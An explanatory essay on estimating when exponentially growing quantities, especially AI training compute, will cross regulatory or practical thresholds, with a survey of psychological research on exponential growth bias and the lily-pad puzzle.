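# How People and Institutions Judge Proximity to Thresholds on Exponential Trends

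## Doubling times, thresholds and time remaining

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period of time. Savings at compound interest grow this way, as do epidemics in their early weeks. The amount of computation that companies use to train their largest AI models has grown this way for more than a decade. The practical question is usually when a quantity will reach some level, for example the day a city's hospitals run out of beds or the month an AI model passes the size at which a law begins to apply. People tend to guess too late a date because they underestimate how fast the quantity grows, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. They also sometimes guess too early, since real trends can slow down and some thresholds are further off than they look. Forecasters, governments facing epidemics, lawmakers and AI companies all have to make these judgements.

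The arithmetic for the right answer is short, and it helps to have it in hand before looking at how people get it wrong.

### From a growth rate to a date

The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is the time it takes to double, and it stays the same as the quantity grows. The base-2 logarithm of a number, log₂, is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to that number, so log₂ 8 is 3. A quantity that grows fivefold in a year doubles log₂ 5, or about 2.32, times, so its doubling time is 12 months divided by 2.32, or about 5.2 months.

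In the AI cases the quantity is usually training compute, the total number of operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for numbers with a decimal point. Training a large model takes a very large number of them. One H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak in a standard 16-bit format. At that speed it would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A cluster of 25,000 such chips could do it in about 46 days, but would take longer in practice because chips don't sustain their peak speed for a whole run.

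Numbers this far apart are easier to handle in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. 10²⁶ is one order of magnitude above 10²⁵. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal factors, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Fivefold annual growth is an increase of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

Now let x be the present level, T the threshold and d the doubling time. After a time t the quantity has gone through t/d doublings, so it stands at x × 2^(t/d). It reaches the threshold when

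x × 2^(t/d) = T

Dividing both sides by x and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives the time remaining:

t = d × log₂(T/x)

In other words, work out how many doublings separate the present level from the threshold, and multiply by the time each one takes.

If a model is trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁶ and compute grows fivefold a year, the ratio T/x is 10. Since log₂ 10 is 3.32 and compute doubles every 5.17 months, reaching the threshold takes 17.2 months. Compute reaches 2 × 10²⁵ after 5.2 months, 4 × 10²⁵ after 10.3 and 8 × 10²⁵ after 15.5, and the last 2 × 10²⁵ takes less than two months. Compute reaches half the threshold only 5.2 months before reaching the threshold, which is what people miss when they make the halfway-point error. At a given growth rate, only the ratio matters, so going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ also takes 17.2 months, although it means adding ten times as much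 compute. If x is already above T, the result is negative, and its absolute value is the time since the crossing.

### What an error does to the date

If an analyst overestimates the present level x threefold, the calculation uses T/(3x) instead of T/x, and the estimated time remaining is too short by d × log₂ 3. At fivefold growth a year, that is 8.2 months. This error doesn't depend on T, so the estimated date is about 8 months too early whether the threshold is near or decades away.

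When the threshold is near, an error of 8 months can be nearly all the time remaining. An analyst who believes a developer has reached 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP will expect it to cross 10²⁶ in under a month. If the true figure is 3 × 10²⁵, nine months remain.

An error in the doubling time, d, has a different effect because d multiplies the whole expression. If the estimate of d is 16% too short, the estimated remaining time is also 16% too short. That error is a few weeks for a close threshold and most of a year for a distant one.

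| Growth a year | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold increase | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 30.2 months | 90.5 months |
| 3.3× | 7.0 months | 23.1 months | 69.4 months |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 19.9 months | 59.8 months |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 17.2 months | 51.5 months |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 15.4 months | 46.3 months |

Mistaking fourfold annual growth for fivefold shifts the estimated time to a threshold by less than 3 months when the quantity has one order of magnitude left to grow. With three orders of magnitude left, the shift is about as large as that from a threefold error in the present level. It is therefore worth measuring the present level when a threshold is a year or two away, but the growth rate deserves most of the attention when the threshold is five or ten years away.

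### How fast training compute has grown

Most public figures on the growth of training compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. The November 5, 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their day, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's summary of its main findings gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Among the five largest models, training compute has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. This is consistent with the annual estimate, because fivefold annual growth means a doubling every 5.2 months, and the 13.3 doublings in a 10,000-fold rise would then take 5.7 years.

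That narrow interval depends on which models are included and over what years. In an earlier analysis, with data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that frontier models after 2018 grew 4.2-fold a year when it left out two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and 3.3-fold when it kept them in. For notable models since February 2022, the central estimate was 4.4-fold, but the 90% interval ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold because two years of scattered points don't determine a slope very well. By the formula, a tenfold increase would take 11 months at the fast end of that interval and five years and eight months at the slow end.

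The longer trend did match the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The Epoch AI analysts started from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and released in May 2020, and projected growth of fourfold to fivefold a year up to GPT-4's release in March 2023. They got 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and their separate estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10²⁵. This is a limited test, because the growth rates came from data that already included GPT-4. With only the data from before GPT-3, they would have had to allow for threefold to sevenfold annual growth, which over those 2.8 years spreads the projection across more than a factor of ten.

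The growth rate may also change. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's November figures. Revenue and funding have let the leading labs grow faster than that, but Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production once they hold a much larger share of the world's chips. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would take 30 months. Longer training runs have also supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, but Epoch AI estimates that by around 2027 they will reach about nine months, beyond which they stop making economic sense. Developers could make up for that with more chips, if they can get them.

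### How little outsiders know about the present level

When a developer doesn't disclose its training compute, outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, describes identifying the chips and the number format, looking up the chips' peak speed, reducing that figure because real runs fall well short of the peak, and multiplying by the number of chips and the length of the run. Any of these inputs may be a guess, so Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels each record by the accuracy of its estimate. "Confident" means accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30, in either direction. At fivefold annual growth, those factors correspond to 8, 17 and 25 months.

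A disagreement from late 2026 illustrates the size of the problem. On November 30 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as about a hundred times below the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷. Four days later Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The two statements can both be true, because a few models could be much larger than the rest. But someone who took Sacks's number as typical of new models would conclude that the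 industry had passed 10²⁶ some 17 months earlier, even though some models that advanced the frontier had not reached it.

Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, had put the original training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure he considered a figure four times lower. He now guessed that Anthropic had used half the chip capacity he had assumed, and a 16-bit number format instead of an 8-bit one, which halves the operations per second on chips of that generation. At fivefold growth per year, a fourfold correction equals about 10 months of growth. Nesov still suspects that Anthropic's largest models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

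Disclosures like Kaplan's are rare. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record for 62 AI systems as of August 12, 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a figure or an estimate for training compute. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had neither, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Costa chose the systems for his own analysis and says they are not a census, so the proportions don't apply to the industry as a whole. Whether a figure exists depends on the developer, the kind of release and the year. Fitting a trend only to the systems with figures therefore means assuming that developers who don't publish resemble those who do. Costa drew largely on Epoch AI's data, so the data behind the fivefold estimate have much the same gap, which is widest for recent systems.

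Fivefold growth a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 would put the largest models of December 2026 at about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Sacks's figure and more than eighty times the ceiling that Kaplan gave for most Claude models. A developer may have completed a training run of that size without disclosing it, or growth may have fallen behind the trend. Sacks's figure would imply about threefold growth a year since GPT-4. There isn't enough public information to tell which explanation is right. The fivefold rate is close to the best published estimate and convenient for worked examples, but it is not a forecast.

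### Real thresholds and proxy thresholds

So far T has been just a number, but its source matters a great deal. Some thresholds are facts about the world, such as the number of intensive-care beds in a region. Officials can count the beds, though hospitals can raise the number by adding more. When patients who need a bed outnumber the beds, some go without, so the harm begins when the curve crosses the threshold.

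A legal threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP is a proxy. Lawmakers chose a round number to stand in for the unknown amount of training compute at which an AI model becomes able to do serious harm, and nothing happens to a model at the number itself. The formula can give the date on which compute will cross the proxy, but models may become dangerous on a different date. At the illustrative rate, if the real danger point were 10²⁷, a model could pass the proxy 17 months before there was much to worry about. If it were 3 × 10²⁵, compute would reach the danger point more than 8 months before the proxy. Uncertainty about T moves the date exactly as uncertainty about x does, and no database records the danger point.

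Operations also differ in how much they improve a model's ability. OpenAI's o1 models had extra training in reasoning after their initial training on text. Epoch AI estimates that for o1-high this stage used less than 10% of the compute used in the initial training of OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. At fivefold growth a year, compute rises by 10% in about three weeks. The extra stage improved ability far more per operation than further initial training would have, but it adds little to the total FLOP that a threshold measures.

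Better algorithms lower the danger point. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that these improvements halve the compute needed for any given ability every year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute then grows tenfold. If the danger point for today's methods were 10²⁶ FLOP and developers now used 10²⁵, they would reach the dangerous ability in 12 months, with a model trained on 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and would reach 10²⁶ FLOP five months later.

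## Why people underestimate exponential growth

Most people who watch a rising number never calculate when it will reach a threshold, though this takes only seconds with a calculator. They judge how fast it is growing from the last few figures and project that forward. Psychologists and economists have measured these estimates since the 1970s and have mostly found them far too low. Researchers agree much less on what people do wrong, or on whether underestimating is always a mistake, since most real growth eventually slows.

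### The pollution experiment

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the experiment that the later literature starts from. Participants saw an index of air pollution for 1970 to 1974, either as a graph or as the numbers 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 (Teichman and Zamir, *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, 2022). Some were asked to estimate the 1979 level by intuition, and others to estimate when the index would reach 25,000 if nobody intervened.

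The five numbers are the first five powers of e (about 2.718), rounded, so the index grows about 2.7-fold a year. In 1979 it should reach the tenth power, 22,026. It passes 25,000 less than two months later, so 1979 is also the answer to the question about the date. In some versions of the experiment, 90% of participants gave a level below half the right one, and two-thirds gave a level below a tenth of it, or about 2,200, which the index would pass in 1976. Participants did no better when they had to estimate the level for every year in between or saw a curve instead of numbers.

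One sample came from a conservation committee in Pennsylvania, whose members had more reason than most people to think about exponential trends. Experience raised the estimates in these experiments. But Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, concluded that the better forecasters had mostly picked larger numbers, more or less regardless of how fast the series was growing.

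In 2022 Hanjo Hamann pointed out two flaws in the design. The printed numbers don't follow an exponential function, and air pollution doesn't have to grow exponentially, so participants could reasonably have assumed a different trend. Because of rounding, the yearly growth factors are 2.33, 2.86, 2.75 and 2.69 instead of a constant. That alone matters little, since continuing at 2.69 still gives about 20,900 in 1979. But other curves fit the same numbers. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all five and reaches only 4,353 in 1979, a fifth of the supposedly correct level. A participant who gave that answer would count among the 90% who got it badly wrong, although it fits the data.

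Two-thirds of people answered below 2,200, which is well under even that curve. But someone who expected pollution to level off could defend almost any number, so these percentages are weak evidence that people made a mistake.

Teichman and Zamir argue that the later research survives the criticism, and they are right about much of it. In studies of savings and loans, participants know the interest rate and that the interest compounds, so there is one correct answer and nobody can object that the growth might slow. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), asked a representative sample of Americans questions of this kind and paid them for accuracy. They estimated that about a third of the sample ignored compounding completely and that 96% underestimated it to some degree.

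Among the other follow-ups, Wagenaar's later work with number series has much the same weakness as the original study. So do studies of coronavirus case forecasts, such as *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (2020), because epidemics do slow down.

### What people do instead of compounding

Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer asked participants to estimate the effect of economic growth and describe their thoughts as they did so. According to Teichman and Zamir, about a third multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods, as if growth were linear. Others did the same but added something for compounding, often too little. The rest guessed or miscalculated in some other way.

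Multiplying the growth rate by the number of years gives nearly the right answer when growth is slow and the period is short. An economy that grows 3% a year for ten years ends up 34% larger, and this shortcut gives 30%. That may be why people keep using it. But a quantity that grows fivefold each year, a rate of 400%, is 125 times its original size after three years, while the shortcut gives 1,200% growth, or 13 times the original size.

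Several researchers have tried to express the error as a formula. Some of these formulas are meant to describe how people think. Others, which Schonger and Sele (2021) call as-if models in *Intuition and exponential growth*, are meant only to predict people's answers. To illustrate them all, suppose a quantity is 1, 5 and 25 in three successive years, and someone has to estimate its value three years after that. The right answer is 25 × 5³, or 3,125.

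Wagenaar and Sagaria assumed that people understand that growth multiplies but underestimate the multiplier. If the true growth factor per period is r, a person shown the series continues it with the factor

k × r^β

The exponent β is below 1, so it shrinks the growth people perceive, and the constant k partly makes up for that. Timmers and Wagenaar report that β was about 0.2 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for those who saw graphs. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, put k at 1 or a little above. With β at 0.2 and k at 1, fivefold yearly growth feels like 1.38-fold growth (5^0.2). A person would then forecast that a quantity of 25 will reach 66 in three years, when it will reach 125 after one.

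Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that people don't extrapolate with an exponential at all, not even a damped one. He was responding to Gideon Keren, who had compared how Israelis and Canadians extrapolate rising prices and had analysed the results with Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula. Jones held that a polynomial fitted Keren's data better. In the simplest case it is a quadratic, a curve whose yearly increases themselves grow by a fixed amount. The quadratic through 1, 5 and 25 is

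y = 8t² − 4t + 1

where t counts years from the first figure. Its yearly increases are 4, 20, 36, 52 and so on, and three years after the 25 it has reached 181.

Levy and Tasoff's formula is for a person who knows the interest rate. They describe people's perceptions as if a fraction α of the interest went on earning interest and the rest went under the mattress. After n periods at rate i, such a person believes that one dollar has become

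(1 + αi)^n + (1 − α) × i × n

The formula gives ordinary compound interest when α is 1, and the multiplication that a third of Christandl and Fetchenhauer's participants used when α is 0. The median American in Levy and Tasoff's sample had an α of 0.6. With fivefold annual growth (i = 4), a person with that α would expect 25 to become 1,103 after three years.

| How the person continues 1, 5, 25 | Forecast three years on | Expected wait until 3,125 |
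|---|---|---|
| Correct compounding | 3,125 | 3 years |
| Compound–simple split, α = 0.6 | 1,103 | 3.9 years |
| Simple interest only, α = 0 | 325 | 31 years |
| Quadratic | 181 | 18 years |
| Damped exponent, β = 0.2, k = 1 | 66 | 15 years |

These figures illustrate the formulas but don't show which is more accurate, because researchers estimated β and α from quite different tasks and nobody fitted either to growth of 400% a year. The table does show that the same person can be badly wrong about the level and only modestly wrong about the date. The median American in Levy and Tasoff's sample would expect about a third of the true level after three years but would be only 11 months late on the date, because a quantity growing this fast soon makes up a factor of three.

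People who underestimate growth expect thresholds to be crossed later than they are, and the error is larger for distant thresholds. Someone who in the long run expects 3.4-fold growth a year instead of fivefold would expect a trend to reach a thousand times its present level about 16 months later than it does.

### Where the formulas disagree

Levy and Tasoff object that Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula predicts that people will underestimate growth even over a single period, before any interest has compounded. Three-quarters of Levy and Tasoff's own sample answered such questions exactly right. The objection is fair if the formula is supposed to cover all exponential growth. But someone reading a number series has to work out the growth factor before applying it, while someone who already knows the interest rate does not. Wagenaar and Timmers thought that most of the error came from working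 out the factor.

Run backwards, the pollution series goes 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, and five years later it is at 3, which few people find hard to believe. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht 21 exponentially shrinking series, with 30 seconds for each and instructions not to use formal mathematics. The students did far better than people had with rising series. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students gave the correct answers.

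Timmers and Wagenaar's explanation is that a falling series covers most of the distance in the part people can see, which leads them to the right range of numbers, while a rising series starts small and does nearly all its growing afterwards. They suggested that officials could therefore publish a falling measure, such as land area per inhabitant instead of population.

The same data count against Jones. A polynomial through a falling series drops too fast, so people who extrapolated that way would have forecast too low, whereas most of the students' forecasts were too high. But Levy and Tasoff found that people underestimate the future value of a depreciating asset, which is the error that extrapolating in a straight line produces. The speed of the decline may explain the difference. For series that started near 1,000, the values that Timmers and Wagenaar fitted to the median student imply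 forecasts that are too low when the decline is slower than about 17% a year and too high when it is faster.

Another group of students estimated when a falling series would reach a given level. They did better than the formula fitted to the level estimates predicted. People may therefore be somewhat better at estimating dates than levels, at least for falling quantities, and the 15-year figure in the table probably understates how well people do when they have to name a date directly.

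Timmers and Wagenaar also tested people with graphs. They showed 27 students pairs of curves, one rising and one falling, that would reach the edge of the figure at the same point. In half of the pairs, the falling curve dropped steeply and then flattened out, while the rising one started slowly and sped up. In the other half, the shapes were swapped. In 67% of comparisons, the students judged that the curve that flattened out would reach the edge sooner, and it hardly mattered whether that curve was rising or falling.

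Their compromise with Jones was that people do estimate a growth factor, but from the differences between successive numbers instead of the ratios. This fits other findings that people extrapolate better when they see the differences printed next to the values, and when they see fewer points. Wagenaar and Timmers found that people forecast better from 3, 20, 148 than from 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148, which covers the same growth over the same time, presumably because the jumps in the shorter series look bigger.

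Later work partly supports Jones's view that people extrapolate exponential growth as if it were quadratic. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extrapolate trends in scatterplots by pointing at the graph or giving a number. Their forecasts of linear trends were precise and nearly unbiased, but they consistently guessed too low when the trend was exponential and the points were scattered around it. A simple model reproduced these results by assuming that people use the data well but sometimes mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic. In this model the mistake is occasional, whereas Jones thought people normally extrapolated this way. The error was smaller when the curve was free of noise, when the vertical axis was logarithmic and when participants knew more mathematics.

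People can easily mistake exponential growth for quadratic growth because a short, noisy stretch of data often fits both. For example, a quadratic and an exponential can both pass exactly through 1, 5 and 25 in three successive years. In the fourth year they reach 61 and 125, about a factor of two apart. A single training-compute estimate for that year, even one that Epoch AI labels "Confident", would not settle which curve the data follow. By the fifth year the curves differ by a factor of 5.5, and one such estimate would be enough to tell them apart.

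### Money, calculators and training

A lack of motivation to be careful doesn't seem to explain why people underestimate exponential growth. When Christandl and Fetchenhauer offered prizes for the most accurate estimates, participants spent significantly more time on the questions but were no more accurate. In another study, which Teichman and Zamir also cite, a team led by Gopi Shah Goda raised the maximum reward for accuracy from $15 to $75, which made no difference either.

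The bias also appears in people's own finances, where the stakes are higher. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) used American household surveys from 1977 and 1983 that included a question about loan interest. According to Levy and Tasoff's summary, households with larger errors on that question had more short-term debt relative to income, saved less, held less of their portfolio in shares and had lower net worth. Long-term debt didn't differ, as Stango and Zinman's model had predicted. In a later paper, they found that the gap between the interest rates paid by the most and least biased borrowers narrowed once the law forced lenders to disclose annual rates. They took this as a sign that lenders had been charging people more for being bad at the calculation.

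This evidence comes from one unpaid survey question, and people's answers also depended on what they thought a typical interest rate was. Levy and Tasoff's measure, built from ten paid questions, is better. In their data, people who account for compounding accurately have 55% to 90% more accumulated assets than people who neglect it completely, after controlling for income, education and age. This is a correlation, and having savings could itself improve accuracy, since it gives people more practice with compound interest.

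Calculators help less than people might expect. Levy and Tasoff's participants were online and could use any tool or ask a friend, yet a third of them still ignored compounding. Craig McKenzie and Michael Liersch told some people to work out their answers with a calculator or pencil and paper and forbade others to do so, and found no difference between the groups. Someone who believes that three years at 400% add up to 1,200% will make the same mistake in a spreadsheet.

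Evidence on whether training reduces the bias is mixed. Advanced students of economics and business who had taken the relevant courses were less biased than other students, but still biased. Schonger and Sele found the bias in a highly educated sample that was aware of it. In Levy and Tasoff's national sample, the size of the bias was unrelated to education or age. Teichman and Zamir cite a large meta-analysis which found that financial education in general may influence decisions made right afterwards but has almost no effect in the long run.

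Feedback greatly improves predictions of exponential growth, at least in the laboratory. When participants in one experiment predicted the next item of a single series a hundred times, and saw the right answer after each attempt, they became very accurate. When they had to predict two steps ahead before seeing the answers, their errors were ten times as large, though still small. In Keren's study, Israelis, who had lived through very high inflation, gave better estimates than Canadians, possibly because years of rising prices had given them similar feedback. Few people get that much practice at predicting the thresholds that matter most, such as when an epidemic will fill the hospitals.

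### What people know about their own errors

People who know they are bad at judging exponential growth could ask for help. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, tested whether people know this about themselves. Financially literate business students answered 14 household finance questions with pen and paper but no calculator. After each answer, they gave the probability that it was within 10% of the right one and the most they would pay to use a calculator on that question. They then answered all 14 questions again with a calculator.

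The payment scheme gave students a reason to bid honestly for the calculator. One randomly drawn question paid up to €15, reduced in proportion to the error, so an answer that was 40% off lost €6. A calculator that would cut the error from 40% to 10% was therefore worth €4.50. The computer drew a random price for the calculator, and students who had bid more than that price were paid for their second answer, minus the price. Bidding more or less than they thought the calculator was worth could only hurt them.

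Some questions were about the future value of a single investment, and the students would probably know that formula. The hardest were about savings plans with yearly contributions, and most students would not know the formula for those. A calculator should help a lot on the easy questions and little on the hard ones.

The students were strongly overconfident in their unaided answers, yet on average they bid too much for a calculator, sometimes far more than it was worth. Their bids had very little to do with how much the calculator helped them. The best predictor was how unsure they felt. They wanted the calculator when a question seemed difficult, but often it couldn't help with those questions because they didn't know what to calculate.

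How difficult an estimate feels is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. Someone who multiplies one year's growth by the number of years, instead of compounding it, may find it easy to estimate when training compute will reach 10²⁶ FLOP and have no particular reason to check the answer.

### Does it make sense to expect a slowdown?

Forecasting researchers call a broader version of this habit trend damping. When people extend a series by eye, their forecasts tend to be too low for rising trends and too high for falling ones, a pattern that Michael Lawrence and Spyros Makridakis described in 1989. One explanation is that people have learned from experience that trends often level off. Bacteria run out of food and epidemics run out of people to infect, so a forecaster who always assumed steady exponential growth would eventually be badly wrong. On this view, the participants in the pollution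 experiment applied a sensible expectation to a question it didn't fit.

Some evidence doesn't fit the view that people underestimate exponential growth because experience has taught them to expect it to slow. People don't expect the interest on a savings account to slow as the balance grows, yet they underestimate compound interest too. Ciccione and colleagues found less underestimation with a clean curve than with a noisy one, but a person who expects growth to slow should expect it of both. Participants who knew more mathematics were also more accurate, which is hard to explain if the underestimation comes from experience of the world.

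People could still be right by accident, damping for bad reasons in a world where growth does slow. Whether they are depends on how much slowing there is before the threshold. Take a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and flattens towards a ceiling K. With x for the present level, T for the threshold and d for the early doubling time, the time to reach T is

t = d × log₂(T/x) + d × log₂((1 − x/K) / (1 − T/K))

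The part before the plus sign is the ordinary formula for exponential growth, and the part after it is the delay that the ceiling causes. If the present level is far below the ceiling, the delay depends almost entirely on how close the threshold is to the ceiling. At an initial rate of fivefold growth a year, the delay is less than a month for a threshold at 10% of the ceiling, 5.2 months at 50%, and 17 months at 90%. The trend never reaches a threshold above the ceiling.

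The intuitive forecaster with the damped exponent in the table, who expects to wait 15 years instead of three, would be right only if the threshold lay within a few billionths of the ceiling. Milder damping can produce quite accurate forecasts when growth has a ceiling. If the quantity that went 1, 5, 25 has a ceiling of 1,000, it will be at 762 three years later. The median American in Levy and Tasoff's sample would predict 1,103, which is much closer than the 3,125 that correct compounding gives.

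Growth can also slow without a fixed ceiling. If growth in training compute slowed from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate at which sales of AI computing power are growing, that would amount to a β of 0.57 in Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula. Most of the people who saw number series had a β of 0.2, so even this slowdown would justify only part of their underestimation. The median American, who perceives fivefold growth as 3.4-fold in the long run, would then overestimate growth.

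Damping a trend, or forecasting that its growth will slow, is sensible when there is a known limit and the threshold is close to it, or when the threshold is far enough away for the growth rate to change first. There is little reason to do it when the threshold is a few doublings away with no limit in between. The reason for damping has to be specific to the case, such as the supply of chips or the number of people still susceptible to infection, because a general feeling that growth can't continue is no guide to when it will stop.

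In the comments on *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, a LessWrong post, one reader argued that a growth model is inadequate if it includes no end to the growth, and that such models lead people to make foolish financial and personal decisions. Another replied that people aren't responsible for predictions they don't make, and that it is enough to put an upper limit on the time axis. That is a reasonable rule for short-range forecasts, as long as people who copy the chart keep the limit.

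Teichman and Zamir point out that people who underestimate how fast a quantity grows in a closed system will also expect it to reach its limit later than it does, as participants did in experiments about duckweed spreading over a pond. They think this error is the most likely reason people join pyramid schemes, which pay members with money from new recruits. If every member has to recruit five others, the fifteenth round requires 30 billion people.

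## The halfway-point error

People can misjudge how close a threshold is even when they are told the growth rate. The best-known demonstration is one of three puzzles given to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates, in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005). In the puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How long does it take to cover half the lake?

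The answer is 47 days, because the patch grows from half the lake to all of it on the last day. The usual wrong answer, 24, comes from the halfway-point error, which is treating half of the threshold quantity as half of the time to the threshold. On day 24 the patch covers 1/2²⁴ of the lake, or about one part in 17 million. In a lake of one square kilometre, that is slightly less than the area of a sheet of A4 paper.

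About half of people get this wrong. In *Cognitive Reflection Test*, Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015) combined data from 118 studies and found that 48% of some 41,000 people answered correctly. Paying people for right answers didn't improve their scores on the test's three puzzles. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) found that of 391 British students, 179 answered 24, 163 answered correctly and 49 gave another wrong answer.

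The error rate varies a lot between groups. In *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, only 15% of 149 participants gave the wrong answer of 24 days to the lily-pad problem, and 79% answered correctly. In Frederick's study, average scores on the three puzzles, which include this one, ranged from 2.2 at MIT to 0.6 at the University of Toledo.

### Why people answer 24

Frederick thought that the wrong number comes to mind at once and that many people don't stop to check it. People who got his puzzles right had often considered the wrong answer first, and some had crossed it out in the margin. The puzzles seemed easier to people who got them wrong than to people who got them right.

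That explanation fits the lily pads less well than the other puzzles. If people answered 24 because they didn't bother to think, they should have answered faster than those who got it right. In Stupple and colleagues' data, students who answered 24 took a median of 25 seconds and those who answered correctly took 28, not a reliable difference. Students who gave other wrong answers were slowest, at 51 seconds. Stupple and colleagues suggest that the question tests insight, because it needs almost no calculation once a person thinks about the last day.

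Two papers explain the answer of 24 days differently. According to *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, people halve the number of days and ignore the exponential growth. *Mindfulness-based stress reduction is linked with an improved Cognitive Reflection Test score* attributes the answer to the wording, since the idea of doubling prompts people to divide 48 by two. Asking when the patch covered a quarter of the lake, for which the correct answer is 46 days, could help distinguish these explanations. Proportional reasoning gives 12 days, but someone who just halves the number would still say 24.

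A person has to ignore compounding altogether, and imagine the patch adding the same area every day, to end up near 24. About a third of Levy and Tasoff's American sample ignored compounding altogether in questions about interest. Merely underestimating the growth rate would give a much later day. Someone who underestimated growth as strongly as most people did when they extrapolated a series of numbers would perceive the daily doubling as growth of 15% a day. At that rate the patch doubles in five days, so if it fills the lake on day 48, it covers half on day 43.

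### Whether people change their answer

Most of the research on this either combines several puzzles or uses another puzzle from Frederick's test, so it is only indirect evidence about the lily-pad puzzle. In the other puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Extra time helps some people. Burič and Konrádová (2021), in *Mindware Instantiation as a Predictor of Logical Intuitions in Cognitive Reflection Test*, gave participants seven seconds to answer each of five such puzzles while remembering a pattern of dots, then let them answer again with no time limit. Both answers were wrong in 37% of cases and right in 28%. In 25% the participant went from wrong to right, and in 9% from right to wrong. Participants therefore corrected about 41% of their wrong first answers.

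People who have already had all the time they want correct far fewer errors. Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023), in *Rationally Irrational*, asked 1,210 people to solve ten puzzles at their own pace and then unexpectedly asked them to solve the same ten again. On average, participants corrected 13% of their errors without help. This share rose to 23% when a hint ruled out the most common wrong answer, and to 27% when they could also earn 10 pence for each right answer.

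The bat-and-ball answer is particularly hard to shift. In *Do we de-bias ourselves*, Raoelison and De Neys gave people 50 versions of the problem, and most answers stayed biased throughout. Frederick and Andrew Meyer later ran 59 studies, mostly on this puzzle. Byrd reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that nearly half of their online participants stuck with 10 cents even after being told it was incorrect.

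The lily-pad error is probably easier to correct than the bat-and-ball error. In the combined data, 48% of people solved the lily-pad puzzle and only 32% solved the bat-and-ball puzzle, and anyone who thinks about the last day can see that the lake was half covered the day before. But someone who has learned not to answer 24 may still make the same mistake with a chart of training compute, where nobody is asking a trick question.

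A few people answer "1 day". Filkuková and Langguth (2021), in *An Alternative Correct Answer to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, describe a participant who explained that the first half of the lake takes 47 days and the second half takes one. They argue that researchers should count "1 day" as correct. It is also more useful than "47 days" to anyone who has to clear the lake before it is covered.

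### Duckweed on a screen

The lily-pad question gives the growth rate in words, but in three experiments published in 1979, Wagenaar and Timmers had people judge by eye how fast duckweed was filling a pond. According to Teichman and Zamir, small squares representing the duckweed gradually covered a 10 by 10 centimetre pond on a computer screen at an exponential rate, and participants predicted how long it would take to cover the pond completely. They overestimated the time because they underestimated the growth.

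Suppose duckweed covers a tenth of a pond and doubles every minute. It will cover the rest in 3.3 minutes. Someone who mistakes this for growth of 60% a minute will expect it to take 4.9 minutes, nearly 50% longer. The error in minutes is largest when the pond looks almost empty.

Checking more often may make the forecast worse. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* mentions that extra data points had also hurt people's forecasts when the displays didn't use numbers. Someone who looks at a pond every hour sees only a long run of small changes.

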